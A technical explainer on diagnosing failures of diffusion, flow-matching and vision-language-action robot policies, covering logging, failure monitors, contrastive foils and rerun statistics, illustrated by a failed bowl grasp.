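# Diagnosing failures of generative robot policies after deployment: interpretability and contrastive explanations

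## What a generative robot policy is and why its failures are hard to explain

A robot policy is the part of a robot's software that turns what the robot senses, and often an instruction in words, into movements. A generative robot policy is a neural network that learns a probability distribution over movements from recordings of people operating robots, then repeatedly samples the robot's next movements from that distribution. A common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which is made by training a network that already handles images and text to output robot actions as well. According to the newsletter Construction Physics, companies that use VLAs include Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia.

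Such robots fail in ways that their makers often cannot foresee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists possible triggers: a change in an object's shape or position, in the lighting or in the phrasing of an instruction, or a background detail unrelated to the task. A recording of the failed attempt shows the dropped cup or the wrong drawer but seldom the reason, and without the reason an engineer has little basis for choosing a repair. Diagnosis after deployment is the search for that reason. It draws on interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, and on research into contrastive explanation, in which "why did it fail?" means "why did this happen rather than that?"

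### Learning from demonstrations

Training starts with an operator steering the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. For RT-2, the 2023 Google model that made the term VLA standard, workers did this more than 130,000 times over 17 months with 13 robots, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

The network then learns by imitation, a method called behavioural cloning. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), the log-probability that the policy π gives to the recorded action a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. This objective measures how closely the policy matches the demonstrator in the recorded situations. It has no term for success and does not account for the consequences of the robot's own later mistakes.

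People demonstrate the same task in different ways. Suppose half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A network trained to output one action by minimising squared error learns the average of the two, which leads into the obstacle. Roboticists call each distinct way of acting a mode, and a generative policy can keep both modes because it learns a distribution over actions and samples from it.

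### How the main policies produce an action

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, borrowed their method from image generation. The policy starts from a block of random numbers in the shape of an action sequence and removes noise from it in K steps, until a usable sequence A⁰ remains. Each step follows

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α · ( Aᵏ − γ · ε(O, Aᵏ, k) + N(0, σ²I) )

O stands for the recent observations, k is the number of steps remaining, and ε is the network, whose output estimates the noise still mixed into Aᵏ. Each step subtracts a fraction γ of that estimate, adds a little fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ², and rescales the result by α. Training adds known noise n to a demonstrated sequence A⁰ and penalises the squared error of the network's estimate, ‖n − ε(O, A⁰ + n, k)‖². The output of ε also acts as a gradient that points away from probable actions, so subtracting it moves the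 sample towards them. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster sampler, DDIM, to generate actions in ten steps, which took a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

Flow matching, a closely related method, joins a noise sample z to a demonstrated action a by a straight line, a(τ) = (1 − τ)·z + τ·a, and trains a network v to predict the velocity a − z from points along the line. *GUARD* (2026), a method for dexterous manipulation, uses this form with the loss ‖v(a(τ), τ, o) − (a − z)‖². To act, the policy draws a new noise sample and follows the predicted velocities from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

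*OpenVLA* (2024), an open model with 7 billion parameters, represents actions as text tokens instead. Each action consists of seven numbers. The model divides the usual range of each number, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 bins, and assigns each bin one of the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. It then learns to predict the next token from 970,000 robot demonstrations. A follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), replaced the token output with a small network that produces continuous numbers.

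*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a model from the company Physical Intelligence, combines the two approaches. It first trains on actions as tokens, which makes training faster, and then adds an "action expert", a smaller set of weights that outputs a flow-matching velocity. At run time, it writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the motion in ten denoising steps. The motion depends on the written subtask instead of the original command. An engineer can therefore read the subtask, and a wrong one is a useful clue. If the subtask is right but the arm misses the plate, the text doesn't help explain why.

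*Beyond Noise Steering* (Zhang, Sun and Xiu, 2026) writes diffusion and flow policies as a = G(o, z), a form that is convenient for diagnosis. The action a is a function of the observation o and the random noise z, and the weights of the network G stay fixed.

### Action chunks and the closed loop

Most of these policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the network produces at once. The robot executes part of the chunk, takes a new image and samples again. Chunks keep motion consistent. If a policy sampled every small movement separately, one sample could follow the left route and the next the right, and the arm would jitter between them. With long chunks, however, the robot reacts late to anything unexpected. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before sampling again worked best on most of their tasks. Physical Intelligence's models generate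 up to 50 actions at once, and π0.5 sends commands to its robots 50 times a second.

Each action changes the scene that the policy observes next, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. Every training image came from a human demonstration, but during a run (one attempt at a task from start to finish), the images depend on the policy's own earlier movements. A slightly misplaced grasp therefore leads to a view that perhaps no demonstrator produced.

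### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence about these policies comes from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The tasks were generated from templates of everyday human activity, and each comes with 50 remote-controlled demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks vary one factor each, either the positions of objects, the kind of object, or the goal. The other 100 tasks mix all three, and ten of them, the Long suite, take many steps. The simulator counts a task as done when a list of conditions holds, for example that one object is on another. Each run is therefore labelled a success or failure, with no account of how that result came about.

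Current models almost always succeed at the original tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 runs (96.75%). *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters the benchmark in seven ways to produce 10,030 task variants, on which ABot-M0 succeeded 80.03% of the time without further training. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found a far steeper fall in earlier models, from above 90% to 0.0%, when it changed objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Some models kept making the same grasping motion after an irrelevant item replaced the target. The *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-PRO* results come from different models and different changes, so they do not measure progress, but they show that a high score on the standard tasks reveals little about why a policy succeeds. A network that replays memorised demonstrations can also achieve a high score.

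### The same scene can end differently

Because the policy samples its actions, a failure may have no cause in the scene. In the task Push-T, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From one position, the tool can go round the block on either side. Chi and colleagues found that their policy went left and right about equally often, keeping to one side within each run. The image therefore doesn't explain why the policy went left in a particular run.

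The starting noise alone can determine which route a robot takes. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) tested this on a task where a robot must reach a finish line past three levels of obstacles, using the DDIM sampler, under which the starting noise is the only source of randomness. Each of 300 noise vectors was held constant through a whole run, and the runs spread over many routes, including undesirable ones. *MOSS* (2026) found that in a navigation task with four possible routes, the first noise sample of a run carries information about the route that follows. Its plot somewhat overstates how well the routes separate, because the projection behind it was fitted with the route labels. The stronger evidence is that sampling noise near the average for one route biased the policy's behaviour.

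Success also depends on the starting noise. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) kept the weights of π0.5 fixed and replaced only the usual Gaussian noise with noise from a learned source that takes the observation into account. Average success rose from 94.65% to 98.10%, which removes nearly two thirds of the failures. For those failures, starting from one noise sample rather than another is a correct explanation, but a video of the run can't show it.

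Sampling also makes the failure rate hard to measure. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a study of four policies on a low-cost arm, estimates that a success rate from ten runs is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. If an engineer changes a lamp and the policy then succeeds eight times out of ten instead of seven, that is almost no evidence that the lamp made a difference.

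### No cheap score for the alternative

Someone who asks why the arm went left wants to know how close it came to going right. A token-based model such as OpenVLA provides part of the answer because it computes a probability for each of the 256 bins for each action dimension. Diffusion and flow policies don't provide a comparable number without considerable extra computation.

A generative policy's distribution over actions a, given an observation o, can be written as p(a | o) = exp(−E(o, a)) / Z(o), where E is low for probable actions and Z is the sum of exp(−E) over every possible action. Z is intractable when actions have many dimensions. Diffusion training avoids computing it by learning only the slope of log p with respect to the action, which does not depend on Z because Z is the same for every action. This makes the policy easy to train, but it also means the policy moves towards probable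 actions without computing how probable they are. For flow policies the exact probability density can be computed, but, as *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) explains, this requires tracking how the density changes along the whole path from noise to action.

Researchers who want to improve policies by trial and error also lack the probability of the final action. *PrT-Flow* (2026) describes several workarounds, including one that uses the probabilities of single denoising steps instead and another that builds a substitute from the training loss. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) extracts the mean and spread of the action from the frozen network, which gives an ordinary Gaussian with a formula for its probability. On 50 simulated kitchen tasks, the resulting policies performed about as well as the two flow policies they came from. This is encouraging for diagnosis too, although the probability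 would be exact only for the Gaussian copy and approximate for the policy that failed.

The training loss does not show how likely the policy is to produce each alternative action. It measures how well the network repairs a corrupted demonstration at each noise level, and the robot never executes these repairs. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* points out that as these models memorise their training actions, the loss on unseen demonstrations gets worse while the actions improve. The remaining option is to draw many samples from the same observation and count how often each alternative appears.

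### Small errors compound

Running in closed loop turns a policy's small errors into large ones. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces this observation to 1988. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert and the learned policy are both simple and the physical system looks harmless. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth. In the paper's experiments, plain squared-error imitation performed worst, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further.

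*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) shows that if the chance of sampling an action that keeps the goal within reach is at most γ at every decision, then the chance of finishing a task of T decisions is at most γ to the power T. For γ = 0.99 and T = 100, this limit is about 37%.

Failures are hard to explain because the cause can come long before the effect. Many of the household tasks in the π0.5 experiments lasted two to five minutes, or 6,000 to 15,000 commands. A plate may fall at the end because the robot's grip was a few millimetres off much earlier. Each command may look fine on its own, and Agia notes that methods that judge one input and output at a time miss failures that build up from several related errors. Tests on stored data can also miss failures. In the low-cost-arm study, some training runs of the same policy produced robots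 that sometimes failed to start moving, and the validation data did not reveal the problem.

### No model of the world to inspect

An engineer can inspect the parts of a classical robot pipeline, which include equations for how the arm moves, an estimate of where things are, and a planned path that software checks for collisions. If the arm hits a cabinet door, the engineer can look up where the pipeline placed the door and whether the path ran through it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) finds that today's methods fall far short of this standard.

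By contrast, the π0.5 network outputs target positions for the arms, gripper and torso and target velocities for the wheeled base, and simple controllers track those targets. Black and colleagues add no trajectory planning or collision detection. When this robot hits the door, there is no stored door position to compare with the real one. Diffusion Policy also predicts actions without predicting the states they lead to, a choice Chi and colleagues made for speed.

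The weights may still contain something like a model of the world. Chi and colleagues show, for the simple case of a linear system under a linear controller, that a policy which correctly predicts several steps ahead must implicitly have learned how the system responds. But that knowledge is stored in millions or billions of unlabeled weights, and nobody can look up what the policy has learned about the door.

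### One visible error, several inner causes

Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that used to fetch juice from the fridge but fails after learning new tasks. It may have lost track of where the juice or the fridge is, or it may have lost the skill of opening the door or grasping the carton. These failures can look alike on video but need different repairs.

When a robot controlled by a VLA handles the wrong object, the network may still have connected the instruction to the right object in the image. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the intended object more than 99% of the time, and the study concludes that the fault lies later, on the path that produces the action. A probe shows only that the information is present, and a network can hold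 information that does not affect its output. Still, the result rules out the simplest explanation, that the network never registered the object, so an engineer would look for the fault in another part of the model.

### Invalid actions between two valid ones

Soh and Lim argue that some failures come from how the generator is built, regardless of the data. They use the term "action hallucination" for an action that breaks physical limits or passes through a solid obstacle. In their example, a robot is going to a microwave behind a kitchen island. It can go around the island on the left or the right, but the island blocks every path in between.

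For a fixed observation o, the robot's action is G(o, z), where z is the noise vector. G is continuous in z, so a small change in the noise makes a small change in the action. Any two noise vectors can be joined by a continuous path. If one yields "left" and the other "right", the action must move gradually from left to right along that path, which takes it through the island. The noise vectors that give these blocked actions fill a region of positive size, which Soh and Lim call the seam, so Gaussian noise has a nonzero probability of landing there.

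Their lower bound on the probability of an invalid action depends on the ratio W/L, where W is half the distance between the valid modes and L is the fastest rate at which the action can change with the noise. For two equally likely modes, and with L holding for all noise vectors, the bound is 1 − 2Φ(−W/L), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 0.1 gives at least 8% invalid actions, and a ratio of 0.01 gives at least 0.8%. Smoother generators have a smaller L, so the bound is higher for them, although engineers usually want smooth generators.

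Contact tasks raise a separate difficulty. A peg enters a hole only if the action falls within a thin band around the correct one, so as the tolerance shrinks, the policy must concentrate its probability more tightly around the correct action. Soh and Lim show that repeated refinement helps, and that the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

The argument about modes assumes continuity and several modes. A policy can avoid the first condition by, for instance, making a discrete choice between left and right before generating the motion. Soh and Lim recommend this, but note that it shifts the difficulty to whatever makes the choice. A policy may also have only one mode in effect. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, cites work showing that the ability to represent several modes does not by itself explain why diffusion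 policies do well, which leaves open how often deployed policies use that ability. The Push-T and navigation results show that some do. Soh and Lim measured invalid actions in models trained on constructed data, so nobody yet knows what share of real robots' failures starts at a seam between modes.

The point holds for diagnosis even if the share is small. The proof assumes the policy knows the scene perfectly, so this kind of failure can occur even when perception is flawless. In that case, attributing the failure to the camera image would be wrong.

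### What an explanation has to answer

A failure can have many causes, so an explanation has to select among them, and the question determines which ones to select. Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* opens with the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but he explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. A contrastive explanation makes the comparison explicit in the form "E happened rather than E′ because of C rather than C′", where the event E is the fact and the alternative E′ is the foil.

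People who ask why something happened mostly don't state the foil, which is the alternative they have in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg had about 200 people read 15 short scenes. One group picked out which foil a questioner had in mind, while others judged what could happen next, what was closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The scenes concerned everyday human actions, but an engineer and a customer who watch the same robot failure may also imagine different things that the robot could have done.

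In LIBERO's spatial suite, the robot must put a certain bowl on a plate while a second, identical bowl stands elsewhere. Suppose the arm picks up the wrong bowl. "Why this bowl rather than the other?" is about position and the words that describe it. "Why the bowl rather than the plate?" is about recognising objects. "Why did it pick up anything, rather than stop?" is about whether the policy has any way to refrain from acting. All three questions apply to the same recording, and a correct answer to one can be useless for the others.

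Interpretability provides ways to answer such questions. It covers any method that ties a network's output to something a person can examine: parts of the input, activity inside the network, or the training data. Mechanistic interpretability studies the activity inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, for example, found internal directions that correspond to notions such as speed and changed them during a run to alter the robot's behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies how π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 respond to altered instructions, partly by activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run into another. The run that is copied from serves as the foil.

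## Recording the failure and choosing what to compare it with

Suppose a robot arm receives the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". It reaches towards the bowl but closes its gripper two centimetres short of the rim, then rises, travels to the plate and opens the empty gripper above it. An engineer who asks why the gripper closed there, and not around the rim, needs a record complete enough to recompute what the policy did and a foil to compare the failed run with.

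### What to log

A policy's output depends on a few inputs, so an engineer who has stored all of them can reproduce each decision later and then change one input at a time.

| Log entry | Use in the bowl example |
|---|---|
| Camera frames, with times | Check whether the rim was visible, and edit the frame later |
| Robot state: commanded and measured positions, gripper opening | Tell a wrong command from an arm that missed the right one |
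| Instruction, and any subtask the policy wrote | Find a wrong target or a wrong subtask |
| Sampled noise, or the random seed | Recompute the same action, or change the image and keep the noise |
| Whole action chunk, including actions the robot did not execute | See when the policy first planned to close the gripper |
| Activations | Compare internal activity with that of other runs |
| Policy version and settings | Load the same network, or compare it with an older one |

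The frames should be the ones that entered the network, after cropping and resizing, because a sharper video from another camera may show a rim that the policy's own image blurs. Commanded and measured positions both matter because the arm can be at fault. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on a cheap arm and listed motor noise, play in the joints, control delay and imperfect calibration among its disturbances. If the policy commanded the right position and the arm stopped short, studying the network will not reveal the cause.

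The sampling noise is the easiest thing to forget to record. Without it, an engineer who edits the image and recomputes the action changes both the image and the random draw. For a sampler such as DDIM, recording the starting noise is enough. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step requires all the draws or the seed that generated them, and a token-based policy requires the seed of its token sampler. Even then, graphics cards can give slightly different results from the same inputs, so it makes sense to recompute a few action chunks soon after the run and check that they match the recorded ones.

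Activations take up the most space. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each is about 8 kilobytes, which is easy to store at every decision. Storing one such vector for each of 300 tokens in each of 32 layers takes about 79 megabytes per decision. An engineer who has the frames, robot state, instruction, noise and exact weights can recompute the activations and needs to store only a small selection. The weights alone don't determine the robot's behaviour, which also depends on the scaling of the action values, the number of denoising steps and the number of actions executed per chunk.

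Successful runs need to be recorded in the same detail, since they may become the foil and can also contain errors. NVIDIA describes a run in RoboLab, its simulation benchmark, in which a policy had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. The policy put in the bottles and also an orange, which still satisfied the literal wording of the task. RoboLab therefore automatically logs events such as wrong-object grasps, dropped objects and gripper collisions, and its dashboard lets a user jump to the frame where each one happened.

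### What European law requires

Manufacturers who sell robots in Europe will have to keep some records from 20 January 2027, when the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive. Its Annex III requires control systems to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. For machines whose behaviour evolves by itself, it also requires data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, which the manufacturer must be able to retain for one year. Both records are meant to prove conformity when a national authority asks for it.

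These duties cover much less than a diagnosis needs. They concern safety functions, such as software that stops the arm when a person comes near, so they would not normally apply to a policy that only moves bowls. The regulation also exempts motor vehicles and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. However, one of its maintenance rules helps engineers by requiring automated machinery to have a connection for diagnostic fault-finding equipment.

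EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 requires the European Commission to move the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation through a further legal act by 2 August 2028. Those requirements include automatic event recording, so the new act could extend logging duties, depending on its wording. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked to postpone the clause containing the five-year log to 11 December 2027, but this request did not change the law.

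### How software notices a failure

A person can watch every run in a laboratory, but a deployed robot needs software to raise an alarm when it fails. Sentinel, a monitor developed by Agia and colleagues, is designed around two kinds of failure. In an erratic failure, the policy keeps changing its plan. In a task progression failure, the policy acts consistently but doesn't complete the task, for example because it stalls or confidently puts an object in the wrong place.

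Sentinel detects erratic failures by exploiting the overlap between action chunks. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, executes eight and plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan then cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A single pair of plans may differ by chance, so Sentinel samples a batch of plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance D between the two batches over the shared actions. It adds these distances up over the run:

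η = D(batch 0, batch 1) + D(batch 1, batch 2) + …

The alarm sounds when η exceeds a threshold γ. Agia sets γ to a high quantile of the final scores from a set of successful runs, the 95th percentile in the experiments. A new successful run of the same kind should then cause a false alarm about 5% of the time. This guarantee does not extend to new conditions or cover missed failures.

To detect failures of task progress, Sentinel prompts a general vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing, given a video of the run so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model, GPT-4o in most tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but slow for one about to hit something.

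In a simulated box-closing task, the overlap test classified 96% of runs correctly. Methods that flag unfamiliar images did badly. When the boxes differed from those in training, three of these methods raised an alarm on every successful run. An unusual object in the frame is therefore a poor indicator of failure, and an engineer should not assume that it caused the error. In tests dominated by failures of task progress, the overlap test caught only 44% of failures, while the combined monitor caught 93% and raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all tasks, the combination detected 18% more failures than either detector alone.

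The evidence from physical robots is limited. In a chair-pushing task with ten successful and ten failed runs, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm, but this result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%. The threshold came from only ten successful runs. A new successful run has about a one in eleven chance of scoring above all ten, so ten runs are too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

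The bowl failure would probably count as a failure of task progress. The arm moves smoothly and without pausing but carries nothing to the plate, so the overlap score could stay low throughout.

A simpler monitor uses only the executed commands. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) found that in 450 runs of three types of policy, the rate at which the motion reversed direction predicted failure for all three, with AUROC values of 0.93, 0.79 and 0.91 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Jerkiness was a good predictor only for the policy with discrete action tokens.

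### Detectors that read activations

A monitor can also use the policy's internal activity. *SAFE* (2025) takes the hidden vector from the last layer of a VLA at each decision and feeds it to a small network, which outputs a failure score. In one version, the scores add up over time. Each training run is labeled only as a success or a failure, and training pushes the scores up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. The alarm threshold varies over time and is again set from successful runs.

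On simulated tasks left out of training, the better version of SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Reading the score takes less than a millisecond. The probabilities that OpenVLA assigns to its own action tokens were nearly useless for detecting failures, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54 on the unseen tasks.

Some of the simulated failures that SAFE caught closely resemble the bowl example: the robot missed the grasp but carried on to the placing motion, and the score crossed the threshold. The physical tests used a Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. In these tests, the alarm came after the arm froze or an object slipped out of the gripper.

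A detector trained in one setting may fail in another. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) address this with contrast sets, which are runs of the same task with something deliberately changed. In simulation, they add objects that the instruction does not mention and that do not block the arm's path, or reword the instruction without changing its meaning. On a Franka arm, they also vary the background, use new objects and combine visual changes with new wording. They run the policy again for each change, so each contrast run has its own actions. They then add these runs to the data for training the detector and setting its threshold.

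On the physical arm, the ROC-AUC score rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for the policy π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for its variant π0-FAST. Rajaprakash and colleagues compute the area only over the alarm settings they tried, and constant guessing scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so these scores are not comparable with SAFE's 0.78. They also report F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. For π0 on the physical arm, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, but flagging every run would have scored 0.73 because most runs failed. SAFECAST improves on SAFE, but the π0 result does not yet show that it is useful as an alarm. The physical data were also scarce, with 76 runs for training π0's detector and 72 for setting its threshold.

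*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor without any failed runs. It fits a linear probe to the activations of π0.5 to estimate the fraction of the task remaining. If a typical successful run takes μ steps, the expected fraction at step t is 1 − t/μ. The alarm sounds when the probe's estimate exceeds this by more than a set margin, meaning the run is behind schedule. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on physical tasks. For diagnosis, the probe's estimate is easier to interpret than a failure score alone. If the estimate kept falling while the gripper was empty, the activations represented a grasp that had not happened. If it stopped falling, the activations reflected the problem, but the arm continued its motion anyway.

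### Sorting failures by what they look like

After collecting failed runs, an engineer needs to sort them. Yu and Qiu fine-tuned three VLAs and an older imitation policy called ACT on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, then ran every policy 20 times on every task, for a total of 320 runs. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 56% of its runs, and ACT in 34%. Success rates varied far more between tasks than between policies. The policies succeeded in 70% to 95% of runs when moving a pen, but in at most 10% when putting a pink block on a plate and removing the others.

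They sort failures into four types:

- Grasp instability: the gripper fails to take hold of the object or lets it slip.
- Repetition loop: the robot repeats movements without getting anywhere.
- State mismatch: the policy continues as if an earlier step had worked, for example by transporting an object it never grasped.
- Precision misalignment: the robot does the right thing but not accurately enough.

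The paper says that each failed run received a single dominant type, but its counts contradict this. Of the 35 failed runs of π0.5, 32 showed grasp instability, 32 a repetition loop and 16 a state mismatch, so most runs must have received several labels. A run can naturally fit more than one type, as in the bowl example, where closing short of the rim is a failed grasp and carrying nothing to the plate is a state mismatch.

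The types describe symptoms, and treating them as causes is risky. Yu and Qiu classify state mismatch as an understanding error, and grasps and loops as execution errors, and they conclude that execution is the main weakness. But a gripper may close short because the network estimated the distance incorrectly, which is a perception error that looks like an execution error. The labels are still useful for choosing which runs to examine together, and for checking after a repair whether a symptom has disappeared or another has replaced it.

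The study also counted recoveries from intermediate failures. π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26, the VLA Wall-X from 8 of 39, ACT from 2 of 31 and the small VLA SmolVLA from 1 of 31. The counts are too small to rank π0.5 above Wall-X, but they show that a run can start to go wrong and still succeed.

### Onset, alarm and point of no return

An engineer needs to distinguish three moments in a failed run. The failure onset is when the run begins to go wrong. The alarm is when a detector's score first crosses its threshold, so its timing depends on the detector and its settings. The point of no return, which researchers have measured for OpenVLA, is when the policy's chance of recovery falls to almost nothing. In a simulator, an engineer can find this point by saving the state at regular intervals, restarting the policy many times from each saved state, and noting where the success rate drops to near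 zero. On a physical robot, the restarts are only approximate because someone has to put the objects back by hand.

Much of a failed run is normal. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that picks up a carrot correctly and fails only when placing it in a bowl. They criticise SAFE for labelling every step of such a run as a failure during training, because this teaches the detector to treat correct actions as failures. Such labelling also makes an early alarm ambiguous, since the detector may have found a real precursor or may only have learned that runs of this kind tend to fail.

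Their own detector learns to score the worst moment of a failed run above the worst moment of a successful one. It estimates the onset as the step at which the failure score rises most sharply:

t_onset = the step t at which s(t) − s(t−1) is largest

The detector also learns to give higher average scores after this step than before it. Park and colleagues found that the estimated onset is close to the one people marked by hand. This estimate can save an engineer from watching hundreds of videos, but it depends on the same activations the engineer may want to study later. Someone should therefore check the onset on video before relying on it.

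The comparison should end soon after the onset. Suppose the bowl policy executes eight actions per chunk, and the gripper closes at action 83. The policy chose this movement at action 80, when it last took an image and sampled a chunk. If the hand was already heading for the wrong spot, the error began at an earlier decision, perhaps at action 72 or 64. The engineer should start from the last decision at which the failed and the successful run still look alike and work forward to action 80. After the gripper closes, the images differ because only one shows a bowl in the gripper. A comparison at action 120 would find many differences, but most would be consequences of the failure.

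The same step number can fall at different points in the task, because one run may approach the bowl more slowly than another. It is therefore better to line up the runs by an event, such as the gripper coming within five centimetres of the rim. The alarm is a poor choice of event because it may come long after the empty gripper has left the bowl, and a successful run may have no alarm at all.

### Choosing the foil

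The most natural foil is a successful run from the same starting position. The scene, instruction and weights are the same, so the differences come from the sampled noise and small physical variations. If the robot fails once and then succeeds in 19 reruns, the engineer should look at the noise or at small physical disturbances. If it fails in most reruns, something about the scene or the policy makes failure likely. The few successes are then valuable because they show what the policy does when it handles the same scene correctly. The best match is usually the successful run that stays closest to the failed one until the onset of the failure. The engineer should use several matches if possible, since any two runs differ in many ways unrelated to the bowl.

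The engineer can also edit the scene or the instruction, for example by switching off a lamp that reflects on the rim, removing another bowl, or replacing "bowl" with "black bowl". This shows whether the policy's success depends on what changed, which comparing unedited runs can't establish. SAFECAST requires that an added object not change the task or be in the arm's way, which is a useful rule here because otherwise the robot may fail for a new reason. Editing a logged frame and recomputing a single chunk is quicker than running the robot again, but it covers only one decision, and the edited image may look unlike anything a camera would produce.

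Sometimes the engineer wants to know why the policy chose a particular action, such as closing the gripper where it did rather than two centimetres further on. The foil is then a different output for the same observation. The engineer can feed the logged observation to the policy 200 times with new noise and count how many action chunks close the gripper around the rim. If 60 do, the policy could produce a good action but happened to sample a bad one. If none do, the chance of sampling a good one is probably below 1.5%, and resampling is unlikely to help. Executing one of the good chunks, in a simulator or on the robot, then shows whether it would have prevented the failure. The foil can also be stopping, for example when the question is why the arm carried on with an empty gripper.

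An earlier version of the policy is the right foil when the robot used to succeed. The engineer feeds the same logged observations to both versions and looks for the first decision where their actions differ by more than the usual spread between samples. This narrows the search to whatever changed between the versions. But a training update changes millions of weights at once, so the comparison doesn't locate the fault inside the network. It also requires the old weights and settings, so they are worth keeping.

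The answer holds only for the foil the engineer picks. The lamp may explain why the robot fails in the evening rather than in the morning, but not why one evening run failed and the next succeeded.

### How many reruns are enough

A success rate stays uncertain even after dozens of runs. In an example from NVIDIA, a policy succeeds in 63 of 70 runs, an observed rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from 80.5% to 95.9%. NVIDIA calculates the interval from the binomial distribution using the Clopper–Pearson method. The lower limit is the success rate at which 63 or more successes in 70 runs would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which 63 or fewer would have that probability. With 1,030 runs, the interval shrinks to between 88.0% and 91.8%, so nearly 15 times as many runs make it about four times narrower.

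Diagnosis usually needs fewer runs than this because it tests whether one change made a difference, and the right change can have a large effect. Suppose the bowl robot fails in 14 of 20 reruns from the same starting position. The engineer switches off the lamp, changes nothing else, and the robot fails in 3 of 20. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split.

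There are 17 failures among the 40 runs. If the lamp is irrelevant, these 17 failures are equally likely to fall on any of the 40 runs. The probability that exactly k of them fall among the 20 runs with the lamp on is

P(k) = C(17, k) · C(23, 20 − k) / C(40, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 14, this is 680 × 100,947 / 137,846,528,820, or about 0.00050. Adding the more extreme cases, k = 15, 16 and 17, gives 0.00053. A difference of this size in the opposite direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0011. If the lamp made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 940 such experiments.

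Smaller improvements are much harder to establish. If failures had dropped from 14 to 10, the p-value would be 0.33, which is very little evidence of an improvement. Even halving them, from 14 to 7, gives 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With 20 runs on each side, an engineer can confirm a cause that accounts for most of the failures but will often miss one that accounts for a third of them.

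The calculation is reliable only if the experiment is run carefully. The engineer should not count the original failure among the 20 reruns, because that run was picked for having failed. The engineer should also mix the two conditions in random order. If all the lamp-on runs come first, a warming motor or a shift in daylight could cause the difference. The number of runs should be fixed in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks good makes false discoveries more likely.

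Trying many changes has a similar effect. If an engineer tests ten irrelevant changes at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 40%. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The lamp result would still be significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.011. In a simulator, the engineer can also give both conditions the same 20 noise seeds. The runs then form pairs, so the appropriate test is no longer Fisher's but McNemar's, which counts only the pairs whose outcome changed.

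## Finding which parts of the camera image drove the action

The bowl robot took its last image before the failed grasp at action 80. It showed the gripper, the plate, the table and the rim of the bowl with the lamp reflected on it. An engineer who has logged that frame can compute how strongly each part influenced the action chunk and overlay the result as a heatmap, called an attribution map or saliency map.

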